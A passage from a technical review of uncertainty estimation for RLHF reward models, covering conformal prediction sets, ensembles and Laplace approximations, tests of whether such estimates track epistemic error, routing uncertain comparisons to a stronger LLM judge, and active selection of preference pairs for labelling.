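| Exactly backwards | 10.25 | 2.56 | 6.41 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The backwards scale gives the widest intervals to the prompts with the smallest errors, yet it has the same overall coverage as the perfect scale. Evidence that ranking spread measures uncertainty would therefore have to come from narrower intervals at the same coverage, or from similar coverage on prompts with wide and narrow spreads.

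In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test where a conformal method places its wide intervals. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts quantiles of each response's rating distribution. Calibration determines how many of the gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to reach 90% coverage.

They then measured prediction error on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, the mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.433 for an ensemble on the half it was most confident about and 0.611 for a model without uncertainty estimates on a random half. Each method makes its own predictions, so part of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than a better measure of uncertainty.

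Like URM's predicted standard deviation, even perfect intervals of this kind would include disagreement between annotators, so their width would not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

### Inferring rewards that nobody observes

We can check coverage for labels and ratings because we observe them, but we never observe the true reward. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses prediction sets for labels to infer sets of plausible relative rewards. For a pair of responses, the relative reward is the margin.

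They train a DPO policy on some of the labelled comparisons and calibrate on the rest. Their nonconformity score, −log p(observed label), puts labels in the same order as 1 − p and so produces the same sets. For each new pair, they keep every margin u that satisfies

P(label is in the prediction set, given margin u) ≥ 1 − γ/α

Here γ is the miss rate permitted for labels, and α is the larger miss rate permitted for margins. In one experiment, γ was 0.04 and α was 0.30, so the prediction set had to have a probability of at least 0.867. If the set contains only "first preferred", the margin must be at least log(0.26/0.04), or 1.87, and if it contains only "second preferred", the margin must be at most −1.87. If the set contains both labels or neither, any margin is allowed.

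The label sets miss at most 4% of the time, so under the true margins the average probability of a label outside the set is at most 0.04. By Markov's inequality, a pair's probability of such a label exceeds 0.133 for at most 30% of pairs, so the true margin is in its set at least 70% of the time.

This argument needs exchangeable pairs, labels that are independent once the pairs are given, and true rewards that produce preferences exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. If the real preference probabilities differ from the formula's by Δ on average, the bound on the miss rate becomes

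α(1 + Δ/γ)

With the settings above, an average difference of 0.04 doubles the bound to 60%, and a difference of about 0.093 leaves no guarantee. Actual coverage can be much higher than guaranteed. In a test with real prompts and simulated rewards, the sets contained the true relative rewards 97.5% of the time, against a guarantee of 70%. Coverage was 98% when each ranking had a 10% chance of having two neighbouring responses swapped.

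These sets measure epistemic uncertainty poorly because their boundaries depend only on γ and α. If a pair's true margin is 1, more labels should narrow a Laplace interval around 1. With the settings above, the conformal set is always either all possible margins or one of two ranges that exclude 1.

Liu and colleagues then train a final policy on unlabelled pairs. They maximise the expected log-likelihood of the preference under the worst margin in each set. With the same settings, this objective favours a predicted preference of 0.867 when the set has one label and 0.5 when it has both. More unlabelled pairs reduce random error in the policy, but Liu and colleagues prove that a bias from the sets can remain.

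LatentCP-DPO was 59.7% accurate on 1,200 human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and ordinary DPO was 58.4% accurate. Both used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. At a target coverage of 90%, both methods produced sets averaging about 1.67 labels. About two-thirds of the pairs therefore got both labels, and those sets can't be wrong. Since LatentCP-DPO's measured coverage was 89%, its one-label sets must have been right only about 67% of the time.

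LatentCP-DPO had a larger advantage over DPO when 20% of the training labels were reversed. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. LatentCP-DPO's objective discourages extreme margins, which limits overfitting to wrong labels. A simpler limit on margins might have a similar effect.

Another experiment used rankings of six responses, which have 720 possible orders. For a Qwen model with eight billion parameters and a target of about 90%, the average set contained 437 orders with LatentCP-DPO and 448 with DPO. An adapted version of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which weights preference pairs by the conformal reliability of their answers, averaged 450. Even the smallest sets, from LatentCP-DPO, contained about 60% of the possible orders on average.

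### Prediction sets as a guide to decisions

Hullman and colleagues question whether coverage is the right goal when someone has to act on a prediction. A prediction set doesn't rank its members. In the first example, the pairs predicted at 0.65 and 0.50 each got a set containing both labels, but only the 0.65 prediction gives a reason to return one response over the other. Someone who knows how bad each mistake would be can use a calibrated probability to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues find no rule for acting on prediction sets that is best in general.

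Conformal sets suit people who want to limit the worst case, since they can choose the action whose largest loss over the labels in the set is smallest. Daheim and Gurevych tried such a rule on peer reviews and tutoring replies written by language models. To review a paper, for example, they built a conformal set of plausible review scores and chose the review with the highest utility under the least favourable score. Worst-case rules sometimes harmed the results by favouring generic text. Rules that averaged utility over the predicted probabilities tended to do better.

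### How optimisation breaks the guarantee

Best-of-N sampling selects responses by their scores, so the winners are not exchangeable with randomly sampled responses. Suppose the reward model overestimates quality by at most 1.3 points for 90% of random calibration responses. If 16 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, best-of-16 returns the one with the largest overestimate. That error is within the 1.3-point limit only if all 16 errors are, so coverage falls from 90% to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The fall would usually be smaller with real candidates, which differ in quality.

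Reinforcement learning causes a similar shift by making high-scoring responses more common. Pan and colleagues' coverage proof assumes that responses produced during training are exchangeable with the calibration data. They acknowledge that severe shifts could make their intervals less reliable, and their experiments use fixed datasets.

The simplest fix is to calibrate on the responses that the system will return. For best-of-16, developers would run the whole selection process on new prompts and collect labels for the winners. Later winners would then be exchangeable with the calibration winners until the next policy update, when developers would need new labels.

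Weighting makes it possible to reuse old labels. In the method that *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes, each calibration example has a weight w, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The new example also has a weight, and its share of the total is

w(new) / (w₁ + … + w₉₉ + w(new))

We don't know the new example's nonconformity, so the method treats it as infinite. If the 99 calibration weights add up to 99, a new response with a weight above 11 has more than 10% of the total weight. The 90% threshold is then infinite, so the interval is unbounded. RLHF can easily produce large weights, because training with a weak KL penalty can change the relative probability of two responses more than fiftyfold.

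Ordinary weighting also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. This assumption fails when a policy learns from the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) derives weights for a single round in which a trained model chooses what to test next, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the approach to many rounds. Computing the exact weights requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, and ten observations have about 3.6 million possible orders.

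Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that using conformal sets to choose a policy creates a further dependence, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. They start from a policy with acceptable risk and cap how much more likely the new policy can make any response. For each cap, they compute a weighted estimate of the risk that includes a worst-case allowance for the next response. They then choose the largest cap for which the estimate stays within a set limit at that cap and every smaller one. In a sequence-design task, the share of infeasible designs rose above 80% without the cap, while the capped policies kept it under control.

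The proof requires exact weights, but the experiments use approximations. The guarantee also applies to the average risk across deployments, so a threshold of 10% would allow a risk of 5% in nine deployments out of ten and 55% in the tenth. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that the risk exceeds the threshold. It adds a safety margin based on the largest underestimate of risk among the candidate policies, and its guarantee holds in the limit as data accumulate.

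Both methods control losses that people can check, such as whether a response contains a false claim. To control errors in the hidden reward, developers would also need a preference model that connects the reward to the labels, like the one LatentCP-DPO uses.

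## How is an uncertainty estimate tested, and what have the tests found?

An uncertainty estimate should be high where a reward model is likely to be wrong. One test is to sort comparisons by the estimate and check whether accuracy falls as the estimate rises. But an estimate that is high whenever the margin between two scores is small can pass this test even if more training would not improve the reward model.

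### Why a link with accuracy proves little

Suppose a reward model has learned the exact Bradley–Terry scores, so it has no epistemic uncertainty. At a margin of 0.2, people choose the higher-scoring response 55% of the time, and at a margin of 4 they choose it 98% of the time. If we count every label that contradicts the ranking as an error, the model is wrong on about 45% of pairs with the smaller margin and 2% of pairs with the larger one, entirely because people disagree with each other.

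The same thing happens with whole prompts. If the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.5 are exactly right, the model's expected accuracy over the ten pairs is 81%. If the scores are twice as large and still exactly right, it is 92%. The model is expected to make more errors when the spread is narrower, even though its preference probabilities are exactly right in both cases.

The problem remains when people are replaced with a gold reward, which removes the noise by always picking the same winner from a given pair. Suppose the errors in a model's margins have a standard deviation of 1 on every pair, and all true margins were equally likely beforehand. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of the perfect model.

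| Predicted margin | Perfect model, judged by single human labels | Model with equal errors everywhere, judged by a noiseless gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The model in the last column is equally uncertain about every pair. Its accuracy still rises with the margin, because an error of a given size is more likely to reverse a ranking when the margin is small. Yang and colleagues found that small-margin rankings agreed with a stronger reward model less often than large-margin ones. We would expect this even if the policy had learned equally well from both kinds of pair.

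Ensembles can have the same problem if we measure their disagreement in probabilities. Two models with margins of −0.5 and 0.5 predict preference probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, while two with margins of 2.5 and 3.5 predict 0.92 and 0.97. The margins differ by 1 in both pairs, but the variance of the probabilities is about 28 times as large in the first pair.

This makes some positive results hard to interpret. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the variance of an ensemble's preference probabilities as a stand-in for prediction error, and report that experiments with a synthetic oracle support this use. But some link between variance and error would appear even if the models' margins varied by the same amount on every comparison.

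Formenti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of error, which requires the oracle's preference to be some distance from 0.5. This excludes comparisons that are nearly tied under the oracle but keeps those where only the models' predictions are close to 0.5.

### Tests that separate ignorance from noise

A better test compares the predicted preference with the true probability instead of with a single label. If the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error as

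q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the two goldfish poems, q and p are both 0.5, so the error is zero however often individual annotators disagree. If Welsh lawyers would prefer one contract 95% of the time and the model predicts 0.5, the error is about 0.71 bits.

Even this measure gives somewhat more weight to errors at small margins. Predicting a margin of 1 when the true margin is 0 gives a divergence of 0.12 (using natural logarithms), while predicting 4 when the true margin is 3 gives only 0.017. The squared error in the margin is 1 in both cases, so it is the safer measure when we know the true margins.

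Even among pairs with the same predicted margin, a useful uncertainty estimate should be higher where the error is larger. The same should hold among pairs whose responses are equally far apart, since distance increases both the margin and the uncertainty about it. If a model predicts a variance, we should also check whether that variance tracks the predicted reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes a Gaussian reward model whose predicted standard deviation stayed strongly correlated with its predicted reward until training included coarse "anchor" labels.

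Another test is to add labels and estimate the uncertainty for the same pairs again. In a simple linear model, quadrupling the labels that cover a feature roughly halves the standard deviation of its weight. The uncertainty estimate should fall most for the pairs whose predictions improve most. A fall across all pairs is weaker evidence, because dividing every interval by the square root of the number of labels would also produce one.

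A fourth test is whether an epistemic estimate is higher on unfamiliar data. If the training comparisons contained only everyday chat, for example, the estimate should be higher on legal questions than on chat. Sun and colleagues made such a comparison, but their measures depended on how close the scores were or on arbitrary zero points. The comparison is more informative if the familiar and unfamiliar pairs have similar score margins.

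When a question has several correct answers, the true margin between them should be zero. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" as an example. A Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. The margin of 18 between the two correct answers corresponds to a predicted preference of almost exactly 1, so anyone who reads small margins as uncertainty would consider the model certain.

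Viswanathan and colleagues measure this failure by a reward model's specificity, the share of pairs of equally good responses whose scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's specificity on this prompt was 25%. It scored correct answers more than 3 points above incorrect ones in 83.3% of cases.

A reward model can be highly accurate even when much of the spread in its scores doesn't reflect quality. Suppose true quality comes in whole steps, and each score has an independent, uniformly distributed error of at most half a step. The model then ranks every unequal pair correctly, but 56% of equally good pairs have scores more than a quarter of a step apart, according to Viswanathan and colleagues' formula.

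A reward model that gives two equally good answers very different scores is wrong about their quality, but more labels would not necessarily correct it. Annotators might prefer Djokovic's name because they recognise it. If so, the model may have learned their preference correctly, and more labels from the same people would confirm the gap.

### What calibration adds

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and its usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the pairs. If one bin holds 60% of the pairs, with an average prediction of 0.70 and an observed frequency of 0.65, and a second holds the other 40%, with 0.90 and 0.80, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4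 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In the tests in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, training on hard labels moderately improved accuracy but tended to worsen calibration, so a more accurate reward model is not necessarily better calibrated.

A model can also be calibrated while giving the wrong probability for every pair. Suppose it predicts 0.7 for a large group of pairs, half with a true probability of 0.95 and half with 0.45. The observed frequency is 70%, so the ECE is zero. More labels could separate the two halves, so the model has a lot of epistemic uncertainty that the calibration test can't detect.

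A model that is well calibrated on one kind of data may be poorly calibrated on another. Sun and colleagues tested an ordinary reward model on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. It ranked 48.8% of the pairs correctly, with an average loss of 1.04. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every pair would have given a loss of 0.69, so the model must have ranked many pairs wrongly by large margins. Averaging five models barely helped, with an accuracy of 50.2% and a loss of 1.03.

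### Ensembles and a known labeller

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, is an early test against a known label distribution. The data were human comparisons of machine-written summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving gave each ensemble member a new random output layer and retrained the whole network. For each member, they also gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

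The predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. But the models did not predict human choices very well. Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people only 61.8% of the time on new Reddit summaries, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 64.8% of the time.

Gleave and Irving tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more when the ensemble's predictions are less accurate. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random according to those preferences. Because they knew the exact probability behind every label, they could measure how far each ensemble's prediction diverged from the truth.

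The Spearman correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions was low. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they match. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value in the study. Larger models did slightly better, and reweighting the training data made no statistically significant difference.

Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates are poor. They suspect that the ensemble members are too similar because they all start from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning stays close to that model, which keeps the number of labels needed low but also limits how much the members can disagree. They suggest pretraining several language models, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

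Even a perfect estimate would not give a correlation of 1, because uncertainty determines only the typical size of an error. Suppose margin errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the pairs and 2 on the other half. An estimate that identified the two halves perfectly would have a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with the size of the errors. If the standard deviations were 0.5 and 2, the correlation would be 0.60. The observed 0.36 is therefore weak evidence of a bad estimate unless we know how much the true uncertainty varied.

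The correlation of 0.36 may also overstate how much information the ensemble has about its margin errors, because the divergence and the variance of the probabilities both tend to be larger near 0.5. That could create a correlation even if the ensemble had no such information. Comparing the ensemble with a single model's margin as a predictor would make the result more informative.

Checking the size of the estimates would avoid the ceiling on the correlation. We could group pairs by the ensemble's variance for the margin and compare that variance with the average squared margin error in each group. If the estimates are right and the model is not systematically biased, the two should be about equal. For example, pairs with an estimated variance of 4 should have an average squared error of about 4.

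Gleave and Irving also used uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried four acquisition rules:

- choose at random
- choose the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 0.5
- choose the pair on which the ensemble members' probabilities vary most
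- pick one member at random and choose the pair to which it gives the highest reward

No rule was significantly better than random choice over five training runs. Gleave and Irving suggest that the second rule failed because it requested labels for pairs on which people disagree. In this dataset, human disagreement varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

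The ensemble rules should have avoided that problem, so their failure fits the low correlation. But the experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that most comparisons of summaries are about equally informative. Drawing only 16 candidates at a time also limited how unusual the selected pairs could be.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks and a last-layer Laplace approximation. Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap, and as true if the response that people preferred has the higher score. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

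| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 20 |
| False | 5 | 15 |

The researchers combine these counts into one ranking score. If W is the share of true predictions, CT the share that are confident and true, and CF the share that are confident and false, then

ranking score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

In the example, W is 0.80, CT is 0.60 and CF is 0.05, so the score is 0.58. If the intervals had no width, every prediction would be confident and the score would be 0.40.

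Intervals that contain no information about epistemic uncertainty can also raise this score. Suppose a perfect Bradley–Terry model predicts a margin of 0.2 on half the pairs and 3 on the other half. With no intervals, the ranking score is 0.31. If we give every reward an interval that extends 1 point in each direction, only the pairs with a margin of 3 count as confident, and the score rises to 0.54. A method therefore has to beat constant-width intervals before its ranking score can be evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* does not include that baseline.

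The researchers also test the calibration of the predicted bounds. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70, the bin adds an error of 0.04 when people prefer the response only 66% of the time, and no error when they prefer it 75% of the time. Very wide bounds pass easily, so this test is useful only alongside a measure that rewards confident, correct predictions.

They trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated it on RewardBench. They used underlying language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but tested the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion because of the compute required.

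The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The methods differed little in calibration. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an error of the bounds below 0.01. One exception in the wider results was the ensemble of small heads on a generic model with 32 billion parameters, where its bounds became much less reliable.

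The starting model mattered more than the method. Some runs started from a general-purpose Qwen model, and others from a Skywork model that its developers had already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. The Laplace approximation and the small heads, which keep the language model's features fixed, did much better when they started from a Skywork model. They did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features, when they started from a general-purpose model.

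This result reflects the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its intervals, because the ranking score rewards accuracy and a model that has already learned from 26 million pairs ranks more responses correctly. The Laplace calculation includes only the new comparisons, so its intervals do not directly reflect the evidence from the earlier training.

Model size also made a large difference, but each increase in size improved the ranking score by less. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models, since confident false predictions declined more slowly than confident true ones increased. The smaller models made more predictions near 0.5, but were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response.

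The researchers left out reinforcement learning so that differences in policy training would not obscure the quality of the estimates. The results therefore do not show which method would produce the best policy.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

An uncertainty estimate can also be tested by using it to choose which comparisons go to a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. If the uncertain comparisons are ones that the reward model gets wrong and the judge gets right, sending them to the judge should raise accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random.

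Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the margin directly, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of single scores. They trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs from HelpSteer2, using a version of Llama with eight billion parameters. Its uncertainty comes from a method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. The network turns the prompt and both responses into a list of 4,096 features, φ, and calculates

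u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ)

where Σ plays the same part as the inverse Hessian in a Laplace approximation. It is large in directions that the training pairs did not cover. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, to help distances in the features reflect real differences. The final prediction is the original margin divided by u, so an original margin of 2 becomes about 1.43 when u is 1.4.

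Here φ describes the whole pair, whereas the earlier Laplace formula used the difference between the two responses' features. A pair of identical responses can therefore have high uncertainty if they are unlike the training data.

In their slides, Xu and colleagues report that accuracy fell as u rose, with a correlation of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that pairs small differences in content with misleading differences in style. They also grouped comparisons by predicted margin and found that average u was higher on the two benchmarks than on the HelpSteer2 data. Grouping by margin makes this better evidence of an epistemic signal than the correlation with accuracy.

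The table shows accuracy when the router sent different shares of the comparisons to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
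| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of comparisons to the judge gave 69% of the improvement from sending them all. Sending a random 44% gave 45% of it, close to the expected 44%. The judge took longer on the uncertain comparisons, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate at equal running time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

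The estimate clearly contains useful information, but random routing is a weak baseline. The study doesn't test a router that sends the comparisons with the smallest margins to the better judge. Such a router should also beat a random one, because rankings with small margins are the easiest to reverse. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these comparisons often reflect human disagreement, which a better judge can't resolve. But without testing a margin router, we can't tell how much information u adds to the margin.

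Some of the improvement could also come from recognising a comparison's subject. On its own, the reward model was right on 59.5% of the mathematics comparisons and 54.2% of the code comparisons in RM-Bench, while the judge was right on 95.7% and 87.8%. Their accuracy on safety differed by less than a percentage point. Sending all the mathematics and code comparisons to the judge would therefore beat random routing, even without identifying which ones the reward model had got wrong.

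Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a policy. Random routing and uncertainty routing each sent about 18% of comparisons to the judge. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult user questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% with random routing and 29.8% with uncertainty routing. The confidence intervals are about ±2 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

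### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare ranking spread with ensembles, Laplace approximations and conformal methods on the same ground truth. The closest is a test by Pan and colleagues, who measured prediction error on the half of the responses each method was most confident about. Their test covered many more methods than the HelpSteer results above, and two more datasets. One of those two, UltraFeedback, has ratings from AI rather than people. The table shows the mean squared error for some of the methods.

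| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

As in *RewardUQ*, the order of the established methods depends on the dataset. Dropout's error was twice the ensemble's on UltraFeedback but a third lower than the ensemble's on PKU-SafeRLHF. The test also has a version of the margin problem, because a method can lower its error by selecting responses whose ratings vary little. Split conformal prediction in its basic form gives every response an interval of the same width, so it can't identify a confident half. If Pan and colleagues used that form, the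 method's advantage over the first row must come from better predictions or from chance.

An experiment could test whether ranking spread measures a reward model's uncertainty by using a gold reward model as the truth. We would draw each training label at random from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which creates a known amount of disagreement and puts the true and predicted margins on the same scale. The test set would have 2,000 prompts from several subjects, with eight responses to each sampled from one policy at one temperature, giving 28 pairs per prompt.

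We would then train reward models on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 comparisons, leaving one subject out of the training data. At each size, we would train 20 times, drawing new comparisons and labels each time. A pair's squared margin error averaged over the 20 runs is a much more stable target than the error from one run, so a good uncertainty estimate could correlate highly with it.

For every prompt, we would record the standard deviation of the scores, the top-two gap and the mean preference entropy from a single model. We would compare these with the standard deviation of the margin from an ensemble, the same quantity from a Laplace approximation, and the width of a conformal interval for the gold margin, each averaged over the prompt's 28 pairs. The main result would be the rank correlation between each measure and the prompt's average squared margin error. Secondary results would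 include the error on the most confident half, and whether the ensemble and Laplace variances are as large as the actual squared errors.

We should hold fixed the differences in length between responses and the distance between them, measured with features from a separate language model. For ensembles and Laplace approximations, we should also hold the predicted margins fixed. We can't do that for ranking spread, because a prompt's average squared margin determines the variance of its scores. We should therefore test ranking spread among prompts whose responses are equally varied.

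The possible readings of ranking spread predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Prompts with equally varied responses | As labels are added | In the subject left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wide spread signals ignorance | Wider spread goes with larger margin errors | Spread narrows as errors fall | Wider spread |
| A narrow spread signals ignorance | Narrower spread goes with larger margin errors | Spread widens as errors fall | Narrower spread |
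| Spread signals no ignorance beyond the variety of responses | No relation with margin errors | No consistent relation with errors | No consistent difference |

If the third hypothesis were true, wide spreads would still be associated with larger margin errors without controlling for distance, and narrow spreads would still be associated with more contradicted labels. Researchers who ran only one of these simple tests could therefore find support for either of the first two hypotheses.

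The linear examples suggest that the answer may depend on how developers train the reward model, since a strong penalty on large weights produces ties in unfamiliar directions and random starting weights produce arbitrary gaps. The experiment should therefore include models trained each way. If a wider spread goes with more error in one kind of model and less error in the other, no single rule for interpreting ranking spread will work for both.

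A gold reward model may also make the same errors as the models under test, especially if they come from the same pretrained language model. A smaller experiment with human annotators would check for this. With 50 independent annotators per pair, the standard error of the observed preference is at most 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a real tie from a strong preference that the reward model failed to detect. A few hundred such pairs would require 10,000 to 20,000 labels.

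## Does choosing comparisons by spread or uncertainty make human labels go further?

Suppose we have 100,000 unlabelled pairs of responses and can pay people to compare 1,000 of them. We could draw the 1,000 at random, or we could explore, using an acquisition rule to pick the pairs whose labels the model should learn most from. Random selection takes almost no compute and gives a varied sample, so a rule that measures the wrong thing can easily do worse than random.

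### How the wrong signal wastes labels

Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins means paying annotators to judge matters of taste, such as the two goldfish poems, and near-duplicates. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, and two of the sampled responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A good reward model would score these almost equally, so a small-margin rule would put the pair near the top, although the annotator's choice couldn't show whether the comment is positive. Comparing "positive" with "Neutral", another pair of samples, could show that.

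A rule that picks the largest margins tends to choose comparisons that earlier labels have already settled. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about either player. A label can't carry more information than the entropy of the prediction, which is 1 bit at a margin of 0 and 0.13 bits at a margin of 4. This limit assumes that the predicted probability accounts for every way the model could be wrong. A single reward model's prediction doesn't, so some large margins are confident mistakes that a label would help correct.

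Ensemble disagreement can avoid both problems when we buy one label at a time. But annotators work in parallel and retraining is slow, so developers usually buy labels in batches. If the rule scores each pair separately, a batch can contain many pairs that address the same gap in the model's knowledge.

In the Welsh contracts example, two equally plausible parameter settings predict preferences of 0.95 and 0.05, so one label would give about 0.71 bits of information about which setting is right. If the same two settings differ this much on 100 pairs in the pool, scoring the pairs separately and adding the scores gives 71 bits. The most we could learn is 1 bit, because there are only two settings to choose between. After the first label, the other 99 can add less than 0.3 bits in total.

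### Gains from a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues tested their large-margin rule (which Xu and colleagues later described backwards) on two language models with about 800 million parameters, training one to complete film reviews positively and the other to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, they used the rule to choose 128 pairs for GPT-4 to label, out of 4,000 for the reviews and 2,048 for the summaries. They then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels collected so far.

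The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's output, averaged over nine runs. GPT-4 compared that output with the untrained policy's output for reviews and with a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | High entropy | Large margin | High entropy, then large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
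| | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The large-margin rule raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. Using 384 summaries chosen by margin gave a slightly better result than using 512 chosen at random. The policy's entropy made little difference on its own, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

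They also checked the labels collected using the rule. As they had predicted, the rule found many more pairs that the policy had ranked confidently and wrongly than random choice did. However, pairs with large margins may also differ more clearly in quality, which would make their labels more reliable too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Combining uncertainty with variety

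Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, address the problem of repeated gaps. Using human comparisons of summaries, they trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with seven billion parameters. They then used the ensemble to estimate how much information each label would add. On Reddit posts, choosing pairs by this estimate alone did no better than choosing at random, which matches Gleave and Irving's null result.

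The pool held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. Each prompt appeared in six or seven comparisons on average, so a batch could easily repeat prompts. In the batches that the ensemble chose, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, therefore adds a second term:

priority = expected information from the label + β · variety of the prompt

Each prompt is a point in the language model's feature space. The variety term is high if the prompt has few close neighbours in the whole pool, and it falls each time the rule chooses a prompt nearby. The program updates it after every choice, so it can steer the rest of a batch elsewhere before any labels arrive. (This term is also an entropy, but it describes the set of chosen prompts and has nothing to do with the entropy of the policy's responses.)

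BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict human preferences equally well on new Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. Both figures come from models trained only on Reddit labels. The reduction in labels on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. On news articles, choosing by the ensemble's information score alone, without the variety term, also beat random choice, so uncertainty may help more when the test data differ from the training data.

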